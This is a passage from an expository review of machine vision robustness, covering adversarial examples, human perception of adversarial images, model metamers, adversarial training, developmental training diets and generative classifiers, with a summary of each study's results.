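*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) shows a photograph of a bear that a network labels "truck" after a subtle change to the image. A change designed to mislead one network often misleads others, even those with a different architecture or different training data.

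A small calculation shows how a change of two levels per pixel could have such an effect. Take grey images of 100 by 100 pixels. Suppose that in one class a faint pattern raises half of the pixels by one level and lowers the other half by one, and that in the other class it does the reverse. Other differences between photographs shift each pixel independently by about 20 levels, so nobody can see the pattern. But a network can average all 10,000 pixels, counting each with the sign it has in the pattern. The pattern contributes 1 or −1 to this average, while the other differences contribute only about 20/√10,000 = 0.2, so the average indicates the class almost perfectly. Moving every pixel two levels against the pattern takes the average from 1 to −1 and reverses the answer. Two levels of random noise would shift it by only about 0.02. (Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are not independent,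 so the example exaggerates how easy such a pattern is to extract.)

### Training on labels that look wrong

Real photographs do contain such patterns, according to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Let the label *y* be 1 or −1. They call a feature *f* useful if the average of *y f*(*x*) over the data is positive, and robustly useful if the average of

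min *y f*(*x* + *δ*)

is still positive, where the minimum is over all allowed changes *δ*. The pattern in the example scores 1 without a change and −1 in the worst case at *ε* = 2, so it is a useful but non-robust feature. At *ε* = 0.5 its worst case would be 0.5, and it would count as robust.

Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature. To test whether networks learn the non-robust kind, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture very slightly so that an already trained network would give it a chosen new label, then relabelled the picture to match. A picture that still looked exactly like a dog to people could be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

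In one version of the experiment, they picked the new class at random. In another, they used a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a "cat". The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and from a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
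| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%. The result for the fixed rule is lower but more informative. In that training set, the visible object predicted the label perfectly. A network that learned only this relationship, for example that things that look like dogs are "cats", would have misclassified every ordinary test picture. The networks labeled 44% or 64% of the test pictures correctly, so they had also learned the faint patterns and often relied on them more than on the visible object.

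This supports the view that some adversarial examples result from shortcuts. A rule based on faint patterns passes the i.i.d. test but fails after a change that people consider irrelevant. Geirhos and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning. A cow on a beach can occur naturally, but someone has to compute an adversarial change for a particular network.

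Ilyas and colleagues tested whether removing fragile patterns from training images would make a network more robust. They used an adversarially trained network to construct images containing mainly the features it used. A new network trained on those images in the ordinary way was fairly robust to adversarial changes. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the images lack the fragile patterns. As a practical remedy, however, the method is circular because it needs a robust network to make the images.

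The theory also explains why an adversarial change made for one network misleads others, since networks trained on similar images should learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures they had altered with a ResNet-50 and relabelled by the fixed rule. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also misled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

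### Features and bugs

The experiment with random labels has a weakness. Altering a picture of a dog towards "cat" might add a faint trace of a feature that people also use, and the new network could learn from that trace. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces can account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. These traces can't easily explain the result of the experiment with the fixed rule, because the much stronger visible features in its images pointed to the wrong class.

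The definition of a useful, non-robust feature also covers features whose fragile part contains no information about the class. An example is the sum of a robust feature, such as furriness, and a quantity that is unrelated to the class but varies greatly with tiny changes to the pixels. The sum still predicts the label on ordinary images, but a tiny change can reverse it, so it counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues credit Goh with this point, which is part of the discussion in his *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). They answer that their experiments rule it out as an explanation, because a network trained only on such uninformative parts could not classify ordinary pictures.

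Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that do not depend on any regularity in the data. They exploit accidents of one network's weights, so they don't mislead other networks, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary pictures. This shows that not all adversarial examples come from predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues had not claimed that they all do, and they reply that networks will remain vulnerable as long as predictive but fragile patterns ("useful non-robust features") exist, unless training discourages networks from using them. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they thank their critics for refining the theory, for instance by making some of these features visible.

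Later work has kept both categories. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights, and notes that the 2019 theory does not cover the bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter standard of usefulness. If the faint patterns were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The paper concludes that they are not real features, which would make them more like shortcuts, useful for attaching labels but not for much else.

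Another explanation doesn't depend on what networks learn. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, that makes some mistakes on noisy images must also have adversarial examples. An image has so many pixels that a small change to each can add up to a large distance. A single misclassified noisy version would then imply that a much smaller, carefully chosen change could also cause an error. If this is right, people have adversarial examples too, though not necessarily the same ones as networks.

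### People are slightly affected too

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether image changes designed to mislead networks also influence people. In their first experiment, 38 people saw an altered photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a series of noise masks, and chose between the photograph's true class and the class the change was meant to suggest. The change was large for an adversarial example, up to 32 levels per pixel value. As a control, the researchers flipped the same change upside down before adding it, which keeps its size but removes most of its effect on networks. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial change than with the control (95% confidence interval). Because a change this large may simply have covered important parts of the object, the researchers also ran experiments with smaller changes and unlimited viewing time.

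In one of these, 389 people compared two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette. One version had a change that made networks more inclined to answer "cat", and the other had a change towards "truck". Some blocks of trials asked people which picture looked more like a cat, and others asked which looked more like a truck. Neither answer fits an omelette, so people could not choose based on the visible object. Always picking the more distorted version would not work either, because the right choice depended on the question.

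For changes between 2 and 16 levels, people chose the version that networks favoured 55% to 57% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. At 2 levels they chose it 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. When people only had to name the object in an altered picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

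Though small, the effect on people is relevant to the dispute about features and bugs, because there is no reason to expect an accident of one network's weights to influence them. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistics of natural images. But they computed the image changes using several networks at once, which favours patterns that many networks share, so the result may not hold for changes that exploit a single network.

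They also asked people whether a photograph looked more like the suggested class when it was changed with convolutional networks or with vision transformers. People more often chose the transformers' version. The transformers' changes followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's preference was weakly correlated with the strength of those edges (0.16).

Earlier experiments had instead tested whether people can predict a network's answer. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often pick the network's label, even for pictures that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly across people and images. It seemed to come from educated guesses, based on superficial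 features such as colour and on the few answers available. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance. Their criticism applies less to the omelette experiment, where the two pictures differed too subtly to allow an obvious guess.

Small changes made by other methods affect people much more. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small changes found with adversarially trained networks strongly disrupted people's choice of category or steered it towards a target category. People had been thought insensitive to changes of that size. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses images on which networks are undecided between two classes, on the hypothesis that different people will see different things in them. Human vision is therefore also sensitive to small changes in some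 directions. Adversarially trained networks predict these directions better than ordinary networks, which predict them poorly.

### When the object changes and the answer stays the same

To study the second failure, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which loses no information about the image. Its output contains as many numbers as its input. Of these, 1,000 are scores for the ImageNet classes, and only these scores determine the label. Because the network is invertible, the researchers could combine the 1,000 scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then run the network backwards to produce the corresponding image.

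The resulting images looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first. This worked for almost any pair of photographs. The network was about as accurate as VGG-19, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet compared with 28.7%. An ordinary ResNet-152 failed in the same way when the researchers searched for images that approximately matched its scores.

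A classifier that outputs 1,000 scores must give many images the same scores, because a photograph contains far more than 1,000 numbers. Much of this invariance is desirable, since a cat should still be classified as a cat when it moves to the left. Surprisingly, the ignored numbers contained nearly everything that people use to recognise the object.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to cross-entropy, and their argument extends the earlier one about gradients that vanish once a simple cue is enough. Let *z*ₛ be the scores and *z*ₙ the ignored numbers. The information *I* that an image *x* contains about its label *y* can be split into two parts:

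*I*(*y*; *x*) = *I*(*y*; *z*ₛ) + *I*(*y*; *z*ₙ | *z*ₛ).

Training with cross-entropy increases only the information in the scores, not what the ignored numbers add to it, so once a few features predict the label, other features can end up among the ignored numbers.

An artificial task confirmed that useful information can end up in the numbers the network ignores. The network learned to tell points on a small sphere from points on a large one, in 100 dimensions, with 100% accuracy. But the researchers could move a point from the small sphere to the large one without changing the network's answer. A second classifier, trained on the ignored numbers, did not fail on those points. The researchers therefore proposed a loss that trains such a classifier to find the label in the ignored numbers and trains the main network to stop it, which pushes information about the class into the scores. Their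 proof that the method works assumes that a change in the images never makes the ignored numbers more informative about the class.

### Noise that a network labels with confidence

The images in these experiments still show an object, but a network can also be confident about images that show nothing. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a CNN would assign to a given class with high confidence, without requiring them to look like anything. They found images that look like white-noise static to people but that a network labelled "lion" with 99.99% confidence. A classifier has to divide its probability among a fixed set of labels, but it doesn't have to give almost all of it to one label.

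The guitar-like pattern of brown curves mentioned earlier is a milder case. Geirhos and colleagues note that networks confidently classify an enormous number of images as "guitar". Some of these look like guitars to people, but many more look like noise, or even like airplanes, cats or food.

However, a search for high confidence could turn up rare oddities, and the final label doesn't show where in the network static and a lion begin to produce the same response. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) addressed both problems in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural photograph at some stage of a network. The researchers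 started from random noise and adjusted it until the activations matched, without requiring the image to look natural or unnatural. Once one stage matches, all later stages match too, and so does the label.

If a network ignored only what people ignore, people should be able to recognise the object in its metamers. About 20 people in each experiment sorted metamers into the same 16 categories used in the distortion experiments. Metamers from the early stages of ordinary ImageNet networks looked much like the original photograph and were easy to recognise. Recognition declined from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last stages, where many of the images looked like noise. All ten networks in the first two experiments showed this decline, including some trained on much larger datasets.

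This test did not support several explanations from the earlier shortcut literature. Self-supervised networks had late-stage metamers that were almost as unrecognisable as those of supervised networks, so class labels are not the only cause. Training on stylised photographs made no difference to how recognisable the metamers were, so texture bias is not the cause. Networks that did better on distorted images did not have more recognisable metamers.

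Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, but training with random changes of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, people recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural photographs, and having only 16 possible answers probably raised their scores. More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two versions of AlexNet with other modifications were equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much more easily than those of the other.

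Other networks could not recognise an ordinary network's late-stage metamers either. The finding that different networks make very similar errors came from photographs and altered versions of them. Training does not determine how a network should respond to an image that resembles noise, so each network may respond in its own way. Metamers are therefore better evidence that networks differ from people than that networks share a shortcut.

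People may have individual invariances too, but nobody can check, because making a person's metamers would require access to all of their brain activity. Feather and colleagues think such idiosyncrasies are not inevitable, since some changes to a network greatly reduced them. They also warn that passing the test proves little, because a system that copied its input would pass, as its only metamer is the original image.

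### What adversarial training achieves and what it costs

Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an allowed change to each image can produce:

average over (*x*, *y*) of max loss(*x* + *δ*, *y*).

The program has to search for a harmful change to every image before each update of the weights. If the search takes ten steps, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary update, training requires roughly eleven times as much computation as it would without the search.

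Adversarial training can also lower accuracy, because the network has to give up fragile features that predict the label. If the visible features in the 100-by-100-pixel example predicted the label only 95% of the time, a robust network would be limited to about 95% accuracy, while a fragile one could use the faint pattern and make almost no errors. Ilyas and colleagues show that accuracy and robustness don't always conflict. In some artificial tasks, one rule is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but only adversarial training finds it. Adversarially trained networks also perform worse on images that are rotated or have random noise, as the comparison with people showed.

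*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reported 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of adversarial attacks, about 3 percentage points above the previous record. More computing power, better synthetic training images and a better balance between network size and the amount of data all helped. The result is a weak guide to how robust the vision-language models of 2026 are, because it is more than two years old and concerns tiny photographs in ten classes. The newer models accept much larger images and answer in free text, so a change to an image can corrupt more than a label.

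The same study suggests that a perfect score on this benchmark is unattainable because some of the altered pictures no longer show a recognisable object. When people were shown the altered pictures that the study's best network got wrong, they failed to identify many of them too. A limit on pixel values doesn't guarantee that an object stays recognisable, particularly in a tiny picture. The benchmark still counts only the original label as correct, so a network gains points by keeping its answer even after the object has disappeared or turned into something else.

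Training a network to resist small changes to an image can make it more likely to keep its answer when a change alters the true class. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that networks trained this way were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made changes within the size limit that altered the class according to human labellers, but not according to the best robust networks of the time. For some of these networks, a correct mathematical proof showed that no change of that size could alter the answer, which guaranteed that they would misclassify the altered images.

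## Training with other images and other goals

Many explanations attribute shortcuts to the training goal. DT Next's *Vision gap*, a popular article on how machine vision differs from human vision, says, "Because AI is graded only on label accuracy, it relies on shortcuts." If the goal is the cause, networks trained for goals other than predicting labels should have fewer of the weaknesses described so far, and networks trained to predict labels should keep them whatever images they are trained on.

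Researchers have tried changing both the training goal and the training images. The results are hard to interpret because a new goal usually comes with more data, a larger network or different augmentation, any of which could cause an improvement.

### A visual diet modelled on childhood

Newborn babies see little detail, little colour and only strong contrasts. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network also benefits from starting with poor vision. They compiled measurements of human sight from birth to the age of 25 and used them to degrade the training photographs, heavily at first and less as training went on, a schedule they call the developmental visual diet. The experiment changed the images but kept the usual goal of labelling them.

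One setting determines how many months of development each pass through the photographs represents. At one month per pass, the simulated age reaches 25 years at the end of the 300-pass training, but at four months per pass it reaches 25 years after only 75 passes.

The diet imitates poor acuity with blur. For a picture *w* pixels wide and an acuity of *x*, the width of the blur is

*σ* = 4 × (20/600) × *w*/(100*x*).

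A person with 20/600 acuity sees at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 600 feet. For a picture 100 pixels wide, the blur is 4 pixels at 20/600 and 0.13 pixels at normal acuity.

For contrast, the program treats the picture as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and deletes every wave whose power is below the threshold

*T* = *βP*(1 − *C*)/max(*t*/*λ*, 1).

Here *P* is the power of the picture's strongest wave, *C* is the contrast sensitivity at age *t* on a scale from 0 to 1, and *β* and *λ* are settings. With *β* = 0.0001 and *C* near 0, the program removes any wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. The threshold falls to zero as *C* approaches 1. For colour, the program mixes a greyscale copy with the original and increases the original's share with age.

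Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A version of the diet tuned for accuracy raised these to 70% and 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and a version tuned for shape reached 90%, the figure that Lu and colleagues cite for four-year-olds. (They report the median over the 16 categories, so their figures are not exactly comparable with the 2019 ones.)

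They picked these versions from a search over many settings, partly by their shape bias, so some of the success on the cue-conflict images comes from selection. But they chose the settings on a smaller collection and kept them for ecoset, ImageNet and eight other architectures, where shape bias also rose. It rose in networks trained with two self-supervised methods as well. The diet therefore helps with or without labels, and training on labels does not force a network to prefer texture.

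### Why contrast mattered most

Earlier researchers who imitated infant vision had mostly used blur. To find out what each aspect of visual development contributes, Lu and colleagues trained networks in which only some aspects developed and the others were mature from the start.

| What develops during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% |
| Acuity | 41% |
| Acuity and colour | 44% |
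| Contrast sensitivity | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Contrast sensitivity alone produced most of the increase. Blur removes fine detail even when it is strong, whereas the contrast threshold removes weak detail, whether coarse or fine. Lu and colleagues argue that strong waves carry an object's overall structure and weak ones mostly carry texture. In their example pictures, which keep only coarse waves, the strong waves still show the object, while the weak ones leave a vague pattern. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 44% and 73%.

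The order of the images in the diet matters as well as the mix. Lu and colleagues tested this by training a network on the same degrees of blur, contrast and colour in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, the network trained in chronological order kept a markedly higher shape bias. The diet is still a form of data augmentation, however, and most of the difference between it and ordinary training is a change in the images.

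### What the diet improved besides shape bias

A high shape bias is weak evidence that a network combines an object's parts, as the visual anagrams showed. Lu and colleagues also tested networks on IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene, such as a forest or a city, are arranged to form an object such as a guitar. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, a network trained on stylised photographs in 14.3%, and a network trained on the version of the diet tuned for shape in 36.2%. This is a large gain, but the last network still missed nearly two thirds of the shapes, which Lu and colleagues say people recognise effortlessly.

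They also report that the network outperformed much larger multimodal models, including GPT-4o at 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 21.2%. This comparison is less convincing. The main text describes these models as "explicitly prompted to spot the shape", but the prompt in the methods section asks only for one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and doesn't mention a hidden shape. A model that names the most obvious object in the scene is following that instruction. Both models are also well behind the multimodal models of 2026.

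On damaged photographs, the balanced version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under severe noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under severe loss of image quality, such as heavy compression. As blur increased, its accuracy fell at about the same rate as people's. But the diet includes blur, so blurred pictures are not an out-of-distribution test for this network. The gains on noise and weather are better evidence because the diet includes neither.

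Accuracy under one gradient-based adversarial attack rose from 11% to 39%. The attack changed pixel values by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255. Adversarially trained networks resisted such attacks well but generalised less well to random noise. On pictures with severe salt-and-pepper noise, networks trained with the diet were about twice as accurate as adversarially trained ones, and they took less than a quarter of the time to train.

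Contrast development contributed most to both shape bias and robustness, but these results do not establish that the network is robust because it uses shape. One could cause the other, or both could result from training on images with their weak frequency components removed. Mummadi and colleagues found that the effects of stylised training on shape bias and robustness were separable.

### Line drawings and event cameras

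Another way to change what a network learns is to train it first on line drawings, which show contours but not surfaces. In *Learning More by Seeing Less*, Li, Liu and Lee (2025) used a program to convert photographs into line drawings, trained a ResNet-18 to label the drawings, and then continued training it on the original photographs. On STL-10, a small collection with ten classes, accuracy on photographs rose from 68.8% to 73.6%. Pretraining on the same photographs repainted in the style of Matisse, Mondrian or Picasso also helped, but less, so extra training on altered pictures doesn't explain the whole gain. On ImageNet, a different network gained only about one percentage point.

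The order of training mattered here too. A network trained on photographs and then on drawings lost nearly all its ability to classify photographs, scoring 13.4%, little better than guessing among ten classes. A network trained on drawings first kept some of its ability to classify them, scoring 29.5% on drawings compared with 16.7% for a network trained only on photographs.

An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures, so it responds to edges and gives no signal from a uniform surface. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, transferred what a network learns from such data to a network that classifies ordinary photographs. The method is distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher network gives to each class. The teacher had trained on ImageNet pictures re-recorded from a monitor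 with an event camera. The student received the original photographs, and its loss was

(1 − *α*) × (cross-entropy with the label) + *αT*² × (distance from the teacher's probabilities),

where *T* is a temperature that makes both networks' probabilities less extreme before the comparison. In the main version *α* was 0.2 and *T* was 3.

The student's shape bias rose well above the baseline's, and it became more resistant to fine-grained noise and changes of colour. Converting the test photographs to greyscale lowered its accuracy by 5.1 points, compared with 11.5 for an ordinary network. But its accuracy on clean photographs fell from 73.9% to 69.7%, or to 53.5% when it learned from the teacher alone. It also did worse than the ordinary network on heavily pixelated pictures, in which large square blocks replace the real edges.

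The cue-conflict test measures only preference, so Kihara and colleagues describe the result as a shift in preference towards shape rather than a reduction in the network's reliance on texture. The student was still a label classifier, with an imperfect teacher added. The change came from data in which edges are the most dependable cue, much as it did with stylised photographs.

### Matching pictures with captions

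CLIP and similar networks learn from captions instead of class labels. In training, an image network turns each picture into a list of numbers and a text network does the same for each caption. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j* in a batch of *N* pairs, the loss for picture *i* is

−log(exp(*s*ᵢᵢ)/Σ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all *N* captions. A matching term asks the same question in the other direction, which picture belongs to a given caption.

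This loss is again cross-entropy, with the captions in the batch as the classes. A caption such as "a brown cow on a beach" describes more of the picture than the label "cow", but the model still only has to tell the right caption from the wrong ones. If no other caption in the batch mentions a beach, it can do so from the sand alone. Image-text training therefore changes the labels much more than the kind of goal, and shortcuts remain possible in principle.

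CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a sentence for each class, and the wording has a large effect. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports that CLIP's shape bias on the cue-conflict images was 80% with one sentence per class and 57% when it averaged over 80 different sentences. Averaging also raised its accuracy on the 17 datasets of the 2021 comparison from 55% to 71%. The image network and the pictures were the same each time, so a CLIP model's shape bias depends on the wording used to test it. A change in wording can produce a difference as large as many that researchers attribute to training.

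### Adding a language model

A vision-language model connects an image network, usually CLIP's, to a large language model that answers questions in text. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of these models on the cue-conflict images. In one task, the model chose from a lettered list of the 16 categories. In the other, it wrote a short description, which a program matched to a category.

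Most of the models relied more on shape than on texture. On the multiple-choice task, their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, compared with 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 96% for people. The descriptions gave similar results, with one outlier at 38%.

Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that language changes how a model uses visual cues, partly because most of the models had a higher shape bias than CLIP's roughly 60%. Their more direct comparison, between each model and its own image network, gives less support for a consistent shift towards shape. Across eleven models, the difference in shape bias ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 points and averaged almost zero. Only four differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. The language model alters individual answers, but most of the high shape bias was already present in the image network.

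For a few models, Gavrikov and colleagues could also measure the probability assigned to each lettered option. Usually one option received nearly all of it. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable answers in only 17.7% of cases, so the losing cue seldom ranked second. They infer that the image network passes on both cues and the language model then discards one. The last layer of an ordinary classifier can similarly override a feature that earlier layers have computed.

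### How far a prompt can shift the answer

If both cues reach the language model, an instruction might change which one it uses. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify either the shape or the texture in a picture. Asking for shape often made little difference, presumably because the models already favoured it, while asking for texture changed their answers more. They then had another language model write, test and improve new prompts. The resulting prompts gave InternVL-Chat 1.1 shape biases ranging from 49% to 72%, with little effect on the total share of answers that matched either cue.

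The search and the final test used the same images, so the range shows that such prompts exist but doesn't measure how well one would work on new images. A larger language model was no easier to steer. Prompts shifted the preference by only about six points when the low spatial frequencies of one image conflicted with the high spatial frequencies of another.

People are also hard to steer. In the 2019 experiment, observers told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70%. The prompted models date from 2024 or earlier, so their exact percentages are a poor guide to current models. The result is still relevant to whether features are missing or only unused, because a prompt adds no visual information. A model's image network must already have encoded any texture or shape that the model reports after a new instruction.

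### Classifying with an image generator

A network that generates pictures can't rely only on cues that separate the classes. Jaini and colleagues turned three text-to-image generators into classifiers without further training.

The method starts from Bayes' rule. If every class is equally likely in advance, the most probable class for a picture *x* is the class *y* with the highest *p*(*x* | *y*), the probability of the picture given the class. A generator estimates this probability, whereas a classifier directly estimates the probability of the class given the picture.

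Two of the generators, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, the type of generator that made the visual anagrams. Take a picture of a dog with a clock's texture. The program adds random noise, then has the generator remove it once with the prompt "A bad photo of a dog", once with "A bad photo of a clock", and so on for all 16 categories. Each prompt gives a different reconstruction. The program repeats this at many noise levels and chooses the class with the smallest value of

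average of *w*ₜ ‖*x* − *x̂*(*x*ₜ, *y*, *t*)‖²,

where *x*ₜ is the picture with noise of level *t*, *x̂* is the reconstruction, and the weight *w*ₜ = exp(−7*t*) gives light noise more influence than heavy noise. Parti, the remaining generator, builds a picture piece by piece, so it can compute the probability of a given picture directly.

Jaini and colleagues tested the generators on the 17 datasets from the 2021 comparison. ViT-22B in the table is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained as a classifier on 4 billion images.

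| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one sentence per class | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 sentences per class | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained with noise | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
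| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

All three generators had a shape bias in the human range of 92% to 99%. Imagen and Stable Diffusion came close to human accuracy on the altered pictures, though neither was trained to classify anything. Imagen also matched people on blurred pictures, where none of the 52 models in the 2021 study had come close.

The generators did much worse than people on rotated pictures. They also had trouble drawing an upside-down dog on request, which suggests that the weakness comes from what they had learned about objects rather than from the classification method. Imagen was poor at recognising pictures that contained only fine detail. Jaini and colleagues suspect that the weights in the formula caused this, so that failure may come from the method.

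Good image generators can be poor classifiers. Muse, another text-to-image model, performed at about chance level even on clean photographs. When it could not generate a convincing version of the requested class, it left the picture nearly unchanged, and the program scored the small distance as a good match. The method is also slow because it needs at least one reconstruction per class, and Jaini and colleagues do not propose it for practical use.

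### How much the noise explains

A generator's high shape bias could come from the goal of generating pictures or from the noise that diffusion models process in training. This noise has equal power at all spatial frequencies, but Kihara and colleagues found that the power in ImageNet pictures falls with spatial frequency *f* roughly as 1/*f*^2.46. Detail eight times as fine therefore has about 170 times less power. Noise as strong as the fine detail barely affects the coarse structure, so a network trained on noisy images learns to depend on coarse structure, which includes an object's overall form.

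Jaini and colleagues tested this by adding the same kind of noise to the training photographs of a ResNet-50, which still learned from ImageNet labels. They emphasise that its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but the 78% was measured on test pictures that also contained noise. On the ordinary test pictures it was 57%, which closes about half the gap between a ResNet-50 and the generators. Longer training may also have contributed to the increase, since the noisy network trained for 300 passes instead of 90.

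Training with noise is not necessary for a high shape bias, since Parti, which is not a diffusion model, reached 92%. Training with noise also does not reproduce the generators' other strengths. The ResNet-50 trained with noise was hardly more accurate on the altered pictures than the ordinary ResNet-50. When the test pictures also contained noise, its accuracy and its error consistency with people fell below the ordinary network's.

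Imagen's error consistency of 0.31 was the highest of any model in the comparison, and it is the best evidence that learning to generate pictures leads to more human-like recognition. But Imagen led CLIP by only 0.03. Jaini and colleagues list three versions of ViT-22B, fine-tuned at different image sizes, with error consistencies of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.28. If image size during fine-tuning can change the score by 0.08, Imagen's lead can't be attributed to its training goal with much confidence. People also still agreed with each other far more than with Imagen.

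On the cue-conflict images, the generators' errors resembled people's much more than other networks' errors did. The generators' high shape bias partly explains this, because a network that gives few shape answers can't reach a high error consistency with people on these images.

Jaini and colleagues also gave generative models ambiguous pictures, such as the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. The models drew a duck facing left when prompted to reconstruct it as a duck, and a rabbit facing right when prompted for a rabbit, which matches how people see the drawing. This is suggestive, but the test used four pictures and had no quantitative score.

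Captioning is also a generative task. Two CapPa models trained to caption 9 billion images were more shape-biased than most classifiers but less so than the text-to-image generators.

### Learning from judgements of similarity

People know that a lizard is more like a dog than a leaf, even if the lizard and the leaf are both green and lie on the same ground. A label doesn't contain this information, because a network that mistakes a lizard for a leaf receives the same loss as one that mistakes it for a snake, provided both assign the same probability to "lizard". Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained networks directly on such relationships in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*).

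Muttenthaler and colleagues began with an existing collection of human answers to the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one that fits least. The collection covers 1,854 objects, too few to retrain a large network, so they first built a teacher model. They kept SigLIP, a large image-text network, unchanged and learned a linear transformation of its output to reproduce people's choices and their uncertainty. The teacher's choices matched people's on 61.7% of new triplets. Guessing would match 33.3%, and no model could exceed about 66.7% because people disagree with each other.

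The teacher then judged triplets of ImageNet photographs, which it can do in unlimited numbers. A program grouped the photographs into broad clusters and drew two from one cluster and one from another. The preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), gives the loss for the student networks. For each triplet, the three similarities between pairs become three probabilities, *p* for the teacher and *q* for the student, and the student minimises

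Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*) + *λ*‖*θ* − *θ**‖².

The sum is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The penalty keeps the student's parameters *θ* close to their values *θ** before this stage, so that the student retains what it learned earlier. The loss doesn't use class labels.

To test the retrained networks, the researchers collected new odd-one-out answers from 473 people. When the three images came from very different categories, the original networks matched the majority answer 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained ones 66% to 69%. A single person matched the majority of the others 62% of the time, so the retrained networks predicted the typical answer better than an individual does. Improvements were smaller on fine distinctions within a category, and DINOv1, which had been the best network at these, stayed at 62.9%.

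The training rewarded something close to agreement with people on similarity, so the results on tests it did not reward are more interesting. Given a single labelled example per class, the retrained networks classified new pictures more accurately than before in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better on all four BREEDS benchmarks, where the training and test pictures of a class show different subgroups. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy improved for every network, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

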